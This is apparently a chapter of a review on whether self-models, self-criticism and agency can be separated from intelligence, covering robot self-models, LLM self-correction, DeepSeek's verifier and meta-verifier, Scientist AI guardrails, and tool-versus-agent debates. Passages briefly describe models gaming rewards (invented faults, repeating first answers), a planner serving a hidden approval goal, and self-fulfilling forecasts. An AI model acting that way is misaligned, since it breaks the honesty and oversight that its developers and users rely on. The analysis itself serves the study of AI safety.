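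The team compared this loop with two versions that chose their movements at random. All three used 16 physical movements and about the same amount of computing. The full loop found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs, and the random versions found it in 7 and 8. The team then shortened one leg to 9.7 cm. The full loop's estimate of the new length was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 5.6 cm and 4.6 cm for the others. With the corrected model, the robot found a new gait and moved forward again. The team measured recovery mainly by the accuracy of the self-model, so it is unclear how much of its walking ability the robot regained.

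The designers had also made the problem easier by restricting the program to flat arrangements of eight limbs. After the damage, they let it adjust only the limbs' sizes, so it could not have represented a jammed motor.

A robot can also recover without diagnosing the damage. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a large repertoire of gaits computed in a simulation of its undamaged body. When the robot was damaged, it tried a few promising gaits and kept one that worked, usually within two minutes. The designers' simulation had already supplied much of the information a self-model would provide, but the robot didn't need an accurate model of its current body.

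In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023; journal version 2025) replaced the hand-built simulator with a neural network that learned from video. An ordinary camera a metre away took pictures of a four-jointed robot arm as it moved through its range. Given the joint angles and a point in space, the network estimates whether the arm occupies that point and whether the camera can see it there. The estimates for many points are combined into a predicted picture. Training reduces the difference between this picture and the real one, and in doing so teaches the network the arm's three-dimensional shape.

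On 2,000 new pictures, the network's predictions were more accurate than either a random training picture or the training picture with the most similar joint angles. Using the model, the arm traced a spiral and moved around obstacles whose positions the team had supplied. When the team then fitted a bent link to imitate damage, the predictions stopped matching the camera's pictures. Retraining on 10 to 10,000 new images reduced the error. Hu and colleagues reported how well the self-model recovered, but not how well the arm could trace a spiral before and after retraining.

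The team compares the method to a person learning from a mirror. However, the software picked out the arm by its colour against a plain background, so the robot, unlike an animal in the mark test, didn't have to discover which object in the picture was itself. The method also worked on a second arm with a differently oriented motor, but the team had to train a new self-model for it.

### Networks that predict their own activity

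A network can also learn to predict what happens inside it. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, sort photographs into ten classes, or judge whether film reviews were favourable. Some of the networks also had to predict the activations in one or more of their own layers. Training reduced a weighted sum of two errors:

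L = w₁ × (error on the main task) + w₂ × (error in predicting the activations)

Training can reduce the second error in two ways. If the network predicts 5 for a unit whose activation is 7, training can raise the prediction or change the weights so that the activation falls. Self-prediction therefore encourages a network to become easier to predict. It made the networks simpler by both of the team's measures. The weights in the final layer clustered more tightly, and the estimated number of effective parameters fell.

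The simpler networks were equally or slightly less accurate on digits and photographs, and slightly more accurate on film reviews. The smallest digit networks failed to learn the digits properly when the team put a large weight on self-prediction.

It is doubtful that these networks had self-models in the sense used here. In the digit networks, the output layer received the same activations it had to predict, so it could have succeeded largely by copying them. The networks also did not use the predictions, and the team removed the prediction outputs before measuring the networks' complexity. The experiment is better evidence that pressure to be predictable simplifies a network than that self-knowledge makes it more capable.

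A partly overlapping team found more practical benefits when several networks had to interact. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) studied attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of an image influences the rest of the network's computation. The networks learned to distinguish pictures of different things, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some also learned to predict their own attention, a task that made up 5% of their training objective.

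Each network then received records of another network's attention, half of them scrambled, and learned to tell which were genuine. Networks that had learned to predict their own attention were better at this, and their attention was easier for other networks to classify. These networks also did better when two networks had to predict each other to paint a scene together. A control experiment indicated that the gains did not come merely from making the networks more complex.

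The gains were limited to tasks that involved judging or predicting attention. Learning to predict its own attention evidently helps a network predict the attention of similar networks. This is what one would expect from the theoretical work of Meulemans and colleagues, in which a self-model is most useful to an agent surrounded by others like it.

In both of these studies, the networks had little opportunity to act on what they predicted about themselves. Tomaszewski (2026) tested this step directly in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* His system disables parts of its own network, records how much worse the network performs, and trains a model to predict the effect of disabling other combinations. Adding the individual effects often gives a good prediction. If disabling part A lowers the score by 2 points and disabling part B lowers it by 3, disabling both will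 probably lower it by about 5. But if A and B are backups for each other, disabling either one has little effect, and disabling both may lower the score by 20.

In an artificial network of 24 components, the self-model detected this pattern in 58 of 60 backup pairs. It missed most pairs that work better together than their separate effects suggest. The system's average error on untried combinations fell by more than half when it had tried 56 pairs instead of 4. Tomaszewski also let the system use its self-model to choose how to rearrange the network. The gap between its choices and the best available ones was about a third smaller than the gap for random choices.

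But a simpler policy, which stored the measured effects without learning how parts interact, did about as well overall. In a larger image-recognition network, the self-model was no better than putting the same effort into testing repairs directly. A rule for choosing informative experiments did no better than chance, although choosing experiments had helped the four-legged robot. The self-model was most useful for decisions about backup pairs, where adding up separate effects gives the wrong answer.

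Language models can learn to predict their own behaviour, such as how they would answer a question they have not yet been asked. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own answers outperformed other models trained to predict the same answers. The experimenters concluded that a model has privileged access to itself. Other researchers replied that models are generally good at predicting similar models, and that a model is most similar to itself. They found no further advantage in self-prediction after accounting for similarity. A person might likewise predict her twin's answers well by imagining her own, without observing anything inside either of them.

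### When further thinking is worth its cost

A self-model can also help a system to decide how long to think. In 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald described how to value a computation by its effect on what the system does next:

value of computation = E[U(action chosen after computing)] − E[U(action chosen now)] − cost

U is how good the result of an action is, and E is the average over what might happen.

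Suppose a navigation program is choosing between two routes. Route A takes 30 minutes. Route B is equally likely to take 20 or 44 minutes, an average of 32, so the program would choose A. It could run a simulation to find out how long B takes, but the driver would have to wait 2 minutes for the result. Half the time, the program would switch to B and the trip would take 20 minutes. Otherwise it would stay with A and the trip would take 30. The average trip would take 25 minutes, so the simulation would save an average of 30 − 25 − 2 = 3 minutes.

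If B might take either 31 or 33 minutes, its average is still 32 and the program's estimate is still uncertain, but the simulation is now worth −2 minutes because no result could make B the better choice. So a measure of confidence isn't enough to determine when a system should keep thinking. The system also needs to estimate whether more thinking could change its choice, and how much that change would gain.

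Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so a system that always did it perfectly might never finish. Russell and Wefald used approximations, such as valuing each computation as if the system would act immediately afterwards. This can make a system stop too soon. Suppose route A takes 30 minutes, while route B has two bottlenecks, each clear half the time, and takes 20 minutes if both are clear but 60 otherwise. Learning that one bottleneck is clear lowers B's average only to 40 minutes, so checking just one never changes the choice. Checking both would reduce the average trip from 30 minutes to 27.5, which is worthwhile if the checks are quick.

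*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, by Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), proposed an architecture in which a separate module decides when to use a slower solver. A fast solver first gives an answer with a confidence level. The module accepts the answer if the confidence is high enough for the stakes, or if there is no time to run the slow solver. Otherwise, it checks the solvers' past performance and running times, and calls the slow solver only if the expected improvement justifies the extra time.

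The module is separable in the sense that both solvers would still work without it, but a system would make avoidable mistakes if it always used the fast solver and waste time if it always used the slow one. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues presented a design without experimental results. They also assumed that the system had already met exactly the same problem often enough to judge its solvers. For an unfamiliar problem, the module would first need a way to identify similar past problems. Liu and colleagues cite later work in which adding metacognitive functions improved decisions and reduced resource use.

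### Asking a model to correct itself

The simplest way to give a language model a critic is to ask it to review its own answer. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues tested this without giving the models any outside feedback. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89% after two. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but their systems decided when to stop revising by using the correct answers, which somebody with a real problem wouldn't have. A system with that help revises only wrong answers, so revision can't make its score worse.

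A year later, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train the skill. The obvious approach is to reward a good second attempt, but a model can then learn to give its best answer first and repeat it. To prevent this, the team first trained the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the model would originally have written. They then gave extra reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one. The results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths, as percentages of all problems, were:

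| | Right at first attempt | Right at second attempt | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| After training | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

After training, the model corrected only slightly more of its wrong answers but spoiled far fewer of its right ones, so most of the improvement in self-correction came from leaving right answers alone. Before training, the model tended to change something when asked to review an answer, even if the answer was right.

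The training also raised the first-attempt score by more than seven points, so it changed more than the model's ability to correct itself. DeepSeek's training in self-assessment similarly changed how its prover wrote proofs. Kumar and colleagues trained a different model for programming, so their results don't show whether a model that learns to correct its maths also gets better at correcting its code.

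Later studies disagree about how much reflection helps. Liu and colleagues cite several in which prompting a model to reflect improved its reasoning, and one in which flawed reflection reinforced a reasoning model's errors. They also consider it unresolved whether language models' metacognitive skills are general or task-specific. Since 2024, some models have begun to check their work without being asked, after training that rewarded only correct answers.

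### A critic with its own critic

Building a reliable critic can take a lot of work. To train DeepSeek's verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its grade and s is the mathematicians' grade.

This reward gave the verifier full marks for correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if the fault it reported did not exist. A prover that relied on such a report would revise sound steps and leave the real fault in place.

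The team therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, on verifier reports that mathematicians had scored. Given the problem, the proof and the report, it assesses whether the reported faults are real and serious enough to justify the grade. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade supported only by invented faults received no reward. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied those quality scores as well as the scores used in the reward, so an independent judge might have found a smaller improvement.

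Each level of checking is easier than the one below it, which weakens the objection that every checker needs a checker of its own. A reader may have to examine every step of a proof to find a fault, but to check a report that step 4 divides by a number that could be zero, the reader only has to look at step 4 and what it depends on. Dennett gives a similar answer to the regress of inner agents, except that here every level still uses a large language model.

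The team used this difference to automate grading. The verifier wrote several reports on each new proof, and the meta-verifier checked every reported fault several times. If these checks confirmed enough of the reports with the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If they confirmed no faults, it received a grade of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading completely. The team reports that its quality checks agreed well with expert judgement. However, mistakes that both the verifier and meta-verifier tend to make could still get through.

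The prover and verifier were only partly separate. The prover started from the verifier's weights, and in the competition tests a single model both wrote the proofs and judged them. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 reports checking each one. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

Besides its Putnam result, this system completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof. In a smaller test, the average quality of its final proofs rose as the team allowed more revisions, up to seven. The published comparisons are mostly with other companies' models, so they don't separate the benefit of better criticism from that of extra computation. Newer systems, such as ProofCouncil, have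 kept criticism as a distinct step.

Competition proofs suit a critic unusually well because a complete proof contains everything needed to check it. Checking a historian's argument about the causes of a war, by contrast, means going to the archives. Shao and colleagues tested their verifier only on competition maths, so its success is little evidence of how well it would judge other kinds of argument.

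### Whether a good critic has to be a good solver

A critic can check answers to some problems without being able to solve them. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. An ordinary mathematical proof is harder to check because it leaves out steps that the writer considers obvious. The reader has to fill them in, which takes some problem-solving.

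In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained some language models to solve school maths problems and others to pick out correct solutions. A large solver with a small verifier did better than a small solver with a large verifier, so a critic can be useful even when it is much less capable than the solver it judges. The team suspected that the small verifier often relied on rough signs of a good solution instead of checking thoroughly, much as an experienced teacher marking homework can notice that an answer looks too large. This works for ranking many attempts at easy problems, but it would not catch a subtle gap in a long proof.

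It also matters whether the critic has to reject bad work or certify good work. A single false step is enough to reject a proof, so someone who couldn't have written the proof may still spot an error in its algebra. To certify the proof, the critic has to judge every step correctly. A weak solver could therefore be useful for finding errors even if its approval meant little.

DeepSeek's prover wrote strong proofs before it could judge them, which shows that a good solver can be a poor critic. DeepSeek did not show the reverse, because it did not build a verifier that was good at judging proofs but bad at writing them. It started the verifier from a model trained in maths and programming, and later turned the verifier into a prover.

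Psychologists use the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ to measure how well people monitor themselves relative to their ability, and it would help in comparing such systems. Liu and colleagues explain that d′ measures how well someone distinguishes the possible answers in a task, while meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A strong solver with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 has a ratio of 0.5, and a weaker solver with 1 for both has a ratio of 1. Their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well, but the weaker solver monitors itself better relative to its ability.

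This measure applies to a system judging its own answers. A separate critic also has to improve as the solver does. Shao and colleagues found that as their prover improved, it produced proofs with faults that the verifier could miss in a single attempt. They used those proofs to train the verifier further. A critic that is good enough for the current solver may therefore fail with a better one.

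## Agency added to a model or left out of it

A language model on its own only produces text, so developers have to add the means to act. A critic added to the model, by contrast, may partly duplicate an ability it already has. Agency therefore looks like the easiest of the three traits to build separately.

### Four features and a research assistant

In 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas divided agency into four features: goals, situational awareness, planning, and the capacity to carry plans out. Someone making tea wants the tea, knows where the kettle is, plans to go downstairs and switch it on, and has the legs and hands to do it. One person usually has all four features, but different people can also supply them. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the goals come from the patient, and the doctor supplies the knowledge, the plan and the action.

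Software can divide them further. Suppose a charity wants to know whether free school breakfasts improve attendance. A research assistant for this job could have five parts:

- a goal file, which contains the question and a rule that only randomised trials count;
- a database of notes on the papers found so far;
- a language model, which reads the goal and the notes and proposes the next step;
- search and statistics programs, which carry out that step;
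- a controller, which passes text between the other parts and stops after 50 searches or once the notes cover five trials.

If the charity changes the goal in the file to one about school lunches, the same model plans different searches. The model can still write a plan for a librarian to follow if the search program is removed. Without the notes, it may propose the same search repeatedly. Although no single part pursues an answer, the assistant as a whole has agency in the sense used here, because it chooses searches for their expected effect on a goal and adjusts as results come in.

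The goal is harder to separate from the planner if the charity asks for "enough evidence to be confident" instead of five trials. A simple counter can recognise five trials, but the model has to judge what is enough, so part of the goal depends on the planner. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists similar questions for designers to settle, such as who may change a goal, when to abandon it, and whether an observation may alter it. If designers leave these questions open, the answers will depend on the model's default behaviour.

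Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also warned that it may be hard to build a strong planner with no goals of its own. If developers had trained the model on users' approval, it might favour searches likely to turn up good news about breakfasts. The goal file would be unchanged, but the plans would partly serve another goal.

### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) names the boundary between a model and its scaffold after Descartes' division between mind and body, but does not endorse his metaphysics. It calls the model the predictive core because the model learned to predict text before anyone gave it the means to act.

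The scaffold and the model exchange text in a loop. The scaffold writes a prompt containing the goal, descriptions of the tools and the results so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool request in a fixed format. The scaffold runs the requested tool, adds the result to the prompt and starts again. If the charity's assistant has used 48 of its 50 searches, the model can take this into account only if the scaffold writes it into the prompt.

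A change in the wrapper can therefore change what the same model does. *The Cartesian Cut* contains no experiments on this but draws on earlier ones. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes did worse than with no documents. In the same year, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and one Llama 2 model's accuracy changed by up to 76 percentage points.

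Both studies tested question answering by models that are now old, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current agents. But the studies show that a model can score poorly because of its scaffold. A small repair to the scaffold may then produce a sudden gain in ability, although the model has learned nothing new.

In animals, the order was reversed, and prediction developed within systems that already controlled a body. *The Cartesian Cut* describes how circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem stabilise posture and breathing, the basal ganglia help select actions, and the cerebellum corrects movements. The cortex adds flexible predictions that influence these older circuits without replacing them. A person who slips on ice starts to regain her balance before thinking about it. Signals about error and arousal constantly pass between the layers. In the research assistant, by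 contrast, doubt about a paper affects the next search only if it appears in the text that the parts exchange.

The layout of brains partly reflects limited energy and evolutionary history, so that comparison is not a reason to copy them. Agency and problem solving can also be partly separated in brains. Laplane's patients, whose basal ganglia were damaged, did almost nothing unprompted but could solve problems when someone asked. By prompting them, other people did part of what a scaffold does for a model.

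### Drexler's bounded services

Some researchers want to keep agency out of AI models and leave it to people. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that general intelligence could take the form of a growing collection of services. Each service produces a bounded result for a specific task, using bounded resources and time, as Lee (2021) explains in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*. A translation service may need wide knowledge of the world, but it doesn't need to plan beyond the document it is translating. Other services would help to develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving without a single agent in charge of it.

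Drexler accepted that people would build agents, but he described them as one kind of product. *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes his view that they are not a "natural or necessary engine of progress". In 2023 he judged that this description was still accurate, although language models were very different from anything he had expected. The same model can now translate a letter in one call and plan searches for a research assistant in the next, so the limits are now set by the task rather than the model.

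A service that only gives advice can still influence what happens. People may stop checking recommendations that are usually right, and a persuasive system can shape which options they consider. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if a user asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the correct answer may be to let the tool carry out the plan. The user can refuse, but then has to accept a worse plan.

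### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that would be highly intelligent but not an agent. This Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could also work out which experiment would best distinguish between the theories. The four-legged robot chose its own movements this way, but a person would decide whether to run the Scientist AI's experiment.

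LawZero, the non-profit developing the design, describes agency as a combination of affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It aims to limit affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence. Intelligence is a part of agency in this description, but not the reverse, so the separation is assumed and still has to be shown by building an intelligent system without agency.

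*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed version. An ordinary language model that reads a web page praising a headache pill learns how people write about pills. The Predictor at the centre of Scientist AI would instead receive the page as a record that the maker's website claims the pill works. It would treat "the pill works" as a separate statement that, if true, might explain the claim.

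Suppose the Predictor starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the pill works. The maker would claim success 90% of the time if the pill worked and 60% of the time if it didn't. The claim therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability from 20% to 27%. An independent trial would show a benefit 80% of the time if the pill worked and 10% if it didn't, so a positive trial after the maker's claim multiplies the odds by 8, to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second component, the Explainer, helps with harder questions by suggesting intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, which the Predictor then assesses.

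The training must also satisfy a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Suppose the Predictor forecasts that a bank will fail, and the forecast starts a run that ruins the bank. If developers rewarded forecasts that came true, the Predictor could learn to make alarming ones. Under the condition, developers may include the bank's failure in the data for a later training run, but may not use it to reward the current Predictor or to choose between versions of the Predictor.

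Any agency would come from a scaffold, with the Predictor as a guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. The guardrail blocks an action if

log-odds(harm if the system acts) − log-odds(harm if it abstains) > α

where α is a threshold that the designers set. If the patch raises the chance of serious harm from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it.

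A Predictor could still turn out dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

They group the possible Predictors by how well each meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because a major harm would require the guardrail to underestimate danger in many coordinated cases, and that C is small because training never rewards consequences. But they have measured neither number. One misunderstanding in a neural network can affect many answers, so coordinated errors may be more likely than they suppose.

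The 2026 work presents a mathematical argument and doesn't test a trained system. It lists what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no finished method, and it doesn't cover the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero also reports experiments, but on existing language models. Scientist AI is therefore a precise proposal for separating intelligence from agency, but there is no evidence yet that the resulting system would be highly intelligent.

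### Gwern's objection

Holden Karnofsky, who helped popularise the idea of "tool AI", described a tool as a program that calculates the best action and shows it to the user. An agent makes the same calculation and then performs the action. If calculating and acting are separate steps in the code, a programmer can remove the acting step without reducing the program's intelligence.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern disputed this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), partly on economic grounds. If a person takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of decisions, so competitors will be tempted to remove the person.

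His other reason is that the calculation itself consists of choices. A system can choose which parts of an input to examine and how long to think. During training, it can choose which examples to study next and how much to change in response to each. It can ask for new data, help design its successor or run experiments. Systems that make these choices well should learn more from the same resources.

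Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number needed. For example, a factory may need to know, to within 0.1°C, the temperature between 0 and 100°C at which a glue fails. This would take roughly a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if the factory tested the middle of the remaining range each time, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave as a tool by taking no action except to answer. He notes that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof applies only to the best possible agent, so it doesn't show that an agent built on a given budget will match a tool.

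The glue tests involve selecting actions for a goal and adjusting to results. But a few lines of code can choose the temperatures, the process ends after ten tests, and a separate program can interpret the results. Scientist AI also makes such choices, because its Explainer selects which statements to consider. So Gwern has a good case that efficient learning requires something to choose what to compute and observe, but it doesn't follow that the model must do the choosing or that it needs goals beyond the inquiry.

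Models that never act also benefit from people's actions. Programs that predict protein structures learned from structures that biologists had decided to measure. Human writing likewise records solutions and corrections that an agent would have to discover with great effort. Chai and Railton, who call inquiry itself a form of agency, could say that such models have borrowed their agency from people. Learning from records works less well where there are few of them, and people seldom write down how to recover from mistakes that only a machine would make. If a model that imitates people has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps.

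### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

AlphaGo supports Gwern's argument in the closed setting of Go. Its network first learned to predict human moves, then improved by playing against itself. The improved network won about 80% of its games against the version trained only to predict human moves.

A 2025 experiment called ReTool comes closer to separating the wrapper from the training. Jiazhan Feng and colleagues gave a language model a program for running code and used reinforcement learning to teach it when to use the program. On a 2024 maths competition, its accuracy was as follows:

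| | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning | 26.7% | 40.9% |
| With reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 67.0% |

The tool alone added about 14 points and reinforcement learning alone about 13, but together they added 40. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the model had also studied examples of tool use before the 40.9% result. Still, the tool helped much more once the model had practised choosing when to use it.

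Those problems are short. In the same year, Alexander Golubev and colleagues trained a model on longer tasks, software repairs that required it to read files, edit code and run tests over dozens of steps. Its success rate on a standard set of repairs rose from about 11% to 20% after training on its own successful attempts, and to 39% after reinforcement learning. This confirms that practice in acting makes a model better at acting, but doesn't show whether the model also became better at answering questions without tools, which is the part of Gwern's claim that matters most for Scientist AI.

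Choices made outside the model can also improve its answers substantially. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT learned to research questions with a web browser by imitating people. Graders preferred a version trained with reinforcement learning to the imitator 58% of the time. When a separate scoring model instead picked the best of 64 answers from the imitator, graders preferred that answer to a single one from the imitator 68% of the time. But generating 64 answers to use one would require a lot of computation for a task that takes hours.

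### Wrapper, trained disposition or both

If agency were only a wrapper around the model, developers could easily remove it by deleting the loop and the tools. The model would keep its knowledge, but the system could no longer reach goals by itself. If agency were only a trained disposition, deleting the wrapper would hide it until someone supplied another. To remove it, developers would have to retrain the model and then check what else it had lost.

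The ReTool results suggest that it is both, and that the two reinforce each other. The balance is also shifting, as *The Cartesian Cut* describes, because reinforcement learning moves decisions about tools, stopping and recovery from the scaffold into the weights. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and argue that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Better performance on long tasks doesn't by itself establish this, because a model can learn to finish the tasks it receives without seeking out new ones.

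Some parts of agency are easier to separate from intelligence than others. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions that are meant to be independent of it: how rigidly a system holds its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal. The second looks separable, because the charity could make its assistant ask permission before every search, which would slow it down but wouldn't make the model worse at judging a trial.

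Persistence is harder to separate, because the proposal defines it partly as changing strategy when the first approach fails. Solving a difficult problem also requires this, even when the only output is a proof. Training a model out of this habit would probably make it worse at mathematics as well as at agentic tasks. External limits on persistence, such as the 50-search rule, avoid this problem on tasks that can be finished within those limits.

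There is therefore good evidence that a system's permissions, tools and source of goals can be separated from its intelligence, but it is doubtful that the learned skill of deciding what to try next can be. A trained Scientist AI would be a much better test. If it did as well on hard questions that require no outside action as models trained by reinforcement learning with similar data and computing power, then a model could reach that level of intelligence without being rewarded for results.

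## Traits that appear in training without being designed

A company can train its model to check its own work, as DeepSeek did with its prover. The convergence claim is that a model trained only to give right answers might learn to check its work anyway, if checking improves the answers.

It is hard to tell whether a language model developed a trait because its task required it, since language models start by imitating people. On many web pages, somebody writes "wait, that can't be right" and starts again. A model that does the same after training may have developed the habit because it needed it to solve its training problems, or it may have copied the habit from people and then learned to use it more often. If it copied the habit, a system that learned the same task without human text might never acquire it.

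### R1-Zero and the word "wait"

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained by reinforcement learning directly after pre-training, without first being trained on examples of good reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model made 16 attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming or logic, with instructions to write out its reasoning before its answer. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places, regardless of how the model reasoned.

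The training procedure then compared each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 attempts) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes everything in the right attempts more likely, including any checking, and everything in the wrong attempts less likely.

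Over 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on a 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. However, DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length at step 8,200, so the late spikes may partly reflect the higher limit.

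DeepSeek's better-known model, R1, is much weaker evidence of convergence. Before applying reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of examples that included reflection and verification. The company attributes R1's vivid style of reasoning mainly to its own engineering.

### Rechecking before the rewards

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same habit in the pre-trained model from which DeepSeek had started. When the team gave it 500 competition maths problems, it already wrote "Aha" and "wait", and sometimes proposed to verify the problem again. Nearly all the other pre-trained models they tested did the same. Reinforcement learning had made the habit more frequent but had not created it.

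DeepSeek's description of its data suggests that the model may have copied the habit of self-correction from people, from earlier models, or from both. The company trained it on ordinary web pages and e-books, but noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also says that the pre-training data included a large amount of written-out reasoning, which allowed the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

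Selection can quickly make a rare habit common. Suppose a model rechecks its work in 1% of its attempts, and these succeed twice as often as the others. If each round of training made every habit as common as it was among the last round's successful attempts, the odds of a recheck would double every round, rising from 1:99 to 128:99 after seven rounds, a probability of 56%. But if no attempt included a recheck, selection could not make rechecking more common. Real training is less regular than this example, but it too can only reward what the model sometimes does.

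The Singapore team also questioned how much the rechecking helped. They collected 100 solutions to each problem on which R1-Zero sometimes rechecked its work, and compared the solutions with and without rechecking. On nearly half of the problems, the solutions with rechecking were no more accurate. This comparison may understate the benefit of rechecking, because a model may recheck mainly when an attempt is going badly. A better test would insert or delete rechecks in half-finished solutions and let the model continue from there.

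Longer solutions aren't necessarily more careful either. The team examined a version of the training procedure that divides the penalty for a wrong solution by the solution's length. With a penalty of 1, a wrong solution of 100 tokens loses 0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens loses only 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong solutions less than short ones. When the team removed this bias, wrong solutions stopped getting steadily longer, and accuracy did not drop.

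Longer solutions could also explain the five- to sevenfold growth in DeepSeek's count of reflective words. On the Singapore team's problems, R1-Zero's solutions were about eight times as long as the pre-trained model's, so rechecking may not have become any more common per page. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different problems.

The team's experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, suggest that the text a model was trained on affects what it can later learn from rewards. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a standard maths test only from 6.4% to 10%. It raised the score of a version first trained on more mathematical text, including questions with worked answers, from 0.6% to 50%. The extra text supplied mathematical knowledge as well as habits of reasoning, so this result doesn't show which of them caused the larger gain.

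### Four habits in a number game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found a way to study the habits separately from the knowledge. They trained models to play Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The team looked for four behaviours in what the models wrote:

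- verification, such as working out that 30 + 4 − 3 is 31 and so misses the target;
- backtracking, such as giving up on sums that begin with 30 + 4;
- setting subgoals, such as deciding to make 8 first;
- backward chaining, such as starting from 32 and noticing that it is 8 × 4.

Two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B, started with similarly low scores. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen had shown all four behaviours more often than Llama, and more often even than a Llama model over 20 times its size, which still seldom backtracked. This counts against a strong version of the convergence claim, because neither greater size nor rewards for correct answers reliably produced the behaviours.

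The team then trained Llama on examples before the reinforcement learning, to test whether the missing habits had held it back. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the reasoning in those examples.

| What Llama studied first | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Reasoning that included backtracking | Similar to Qwen's or higher |
| Reasoning with all four behaviours but only wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |
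| Empty reasoning | 30–35% |
| Meaningless filler as long as the real reasoning | 30–35% |

The filler shows that Llama didn't improve merely by writing more, and the wrong answers show that it didn't need correct solutions to study. A pupil can likewise learn to check sums from a textbook with misprinted answers, because the worked steps still show how to check.

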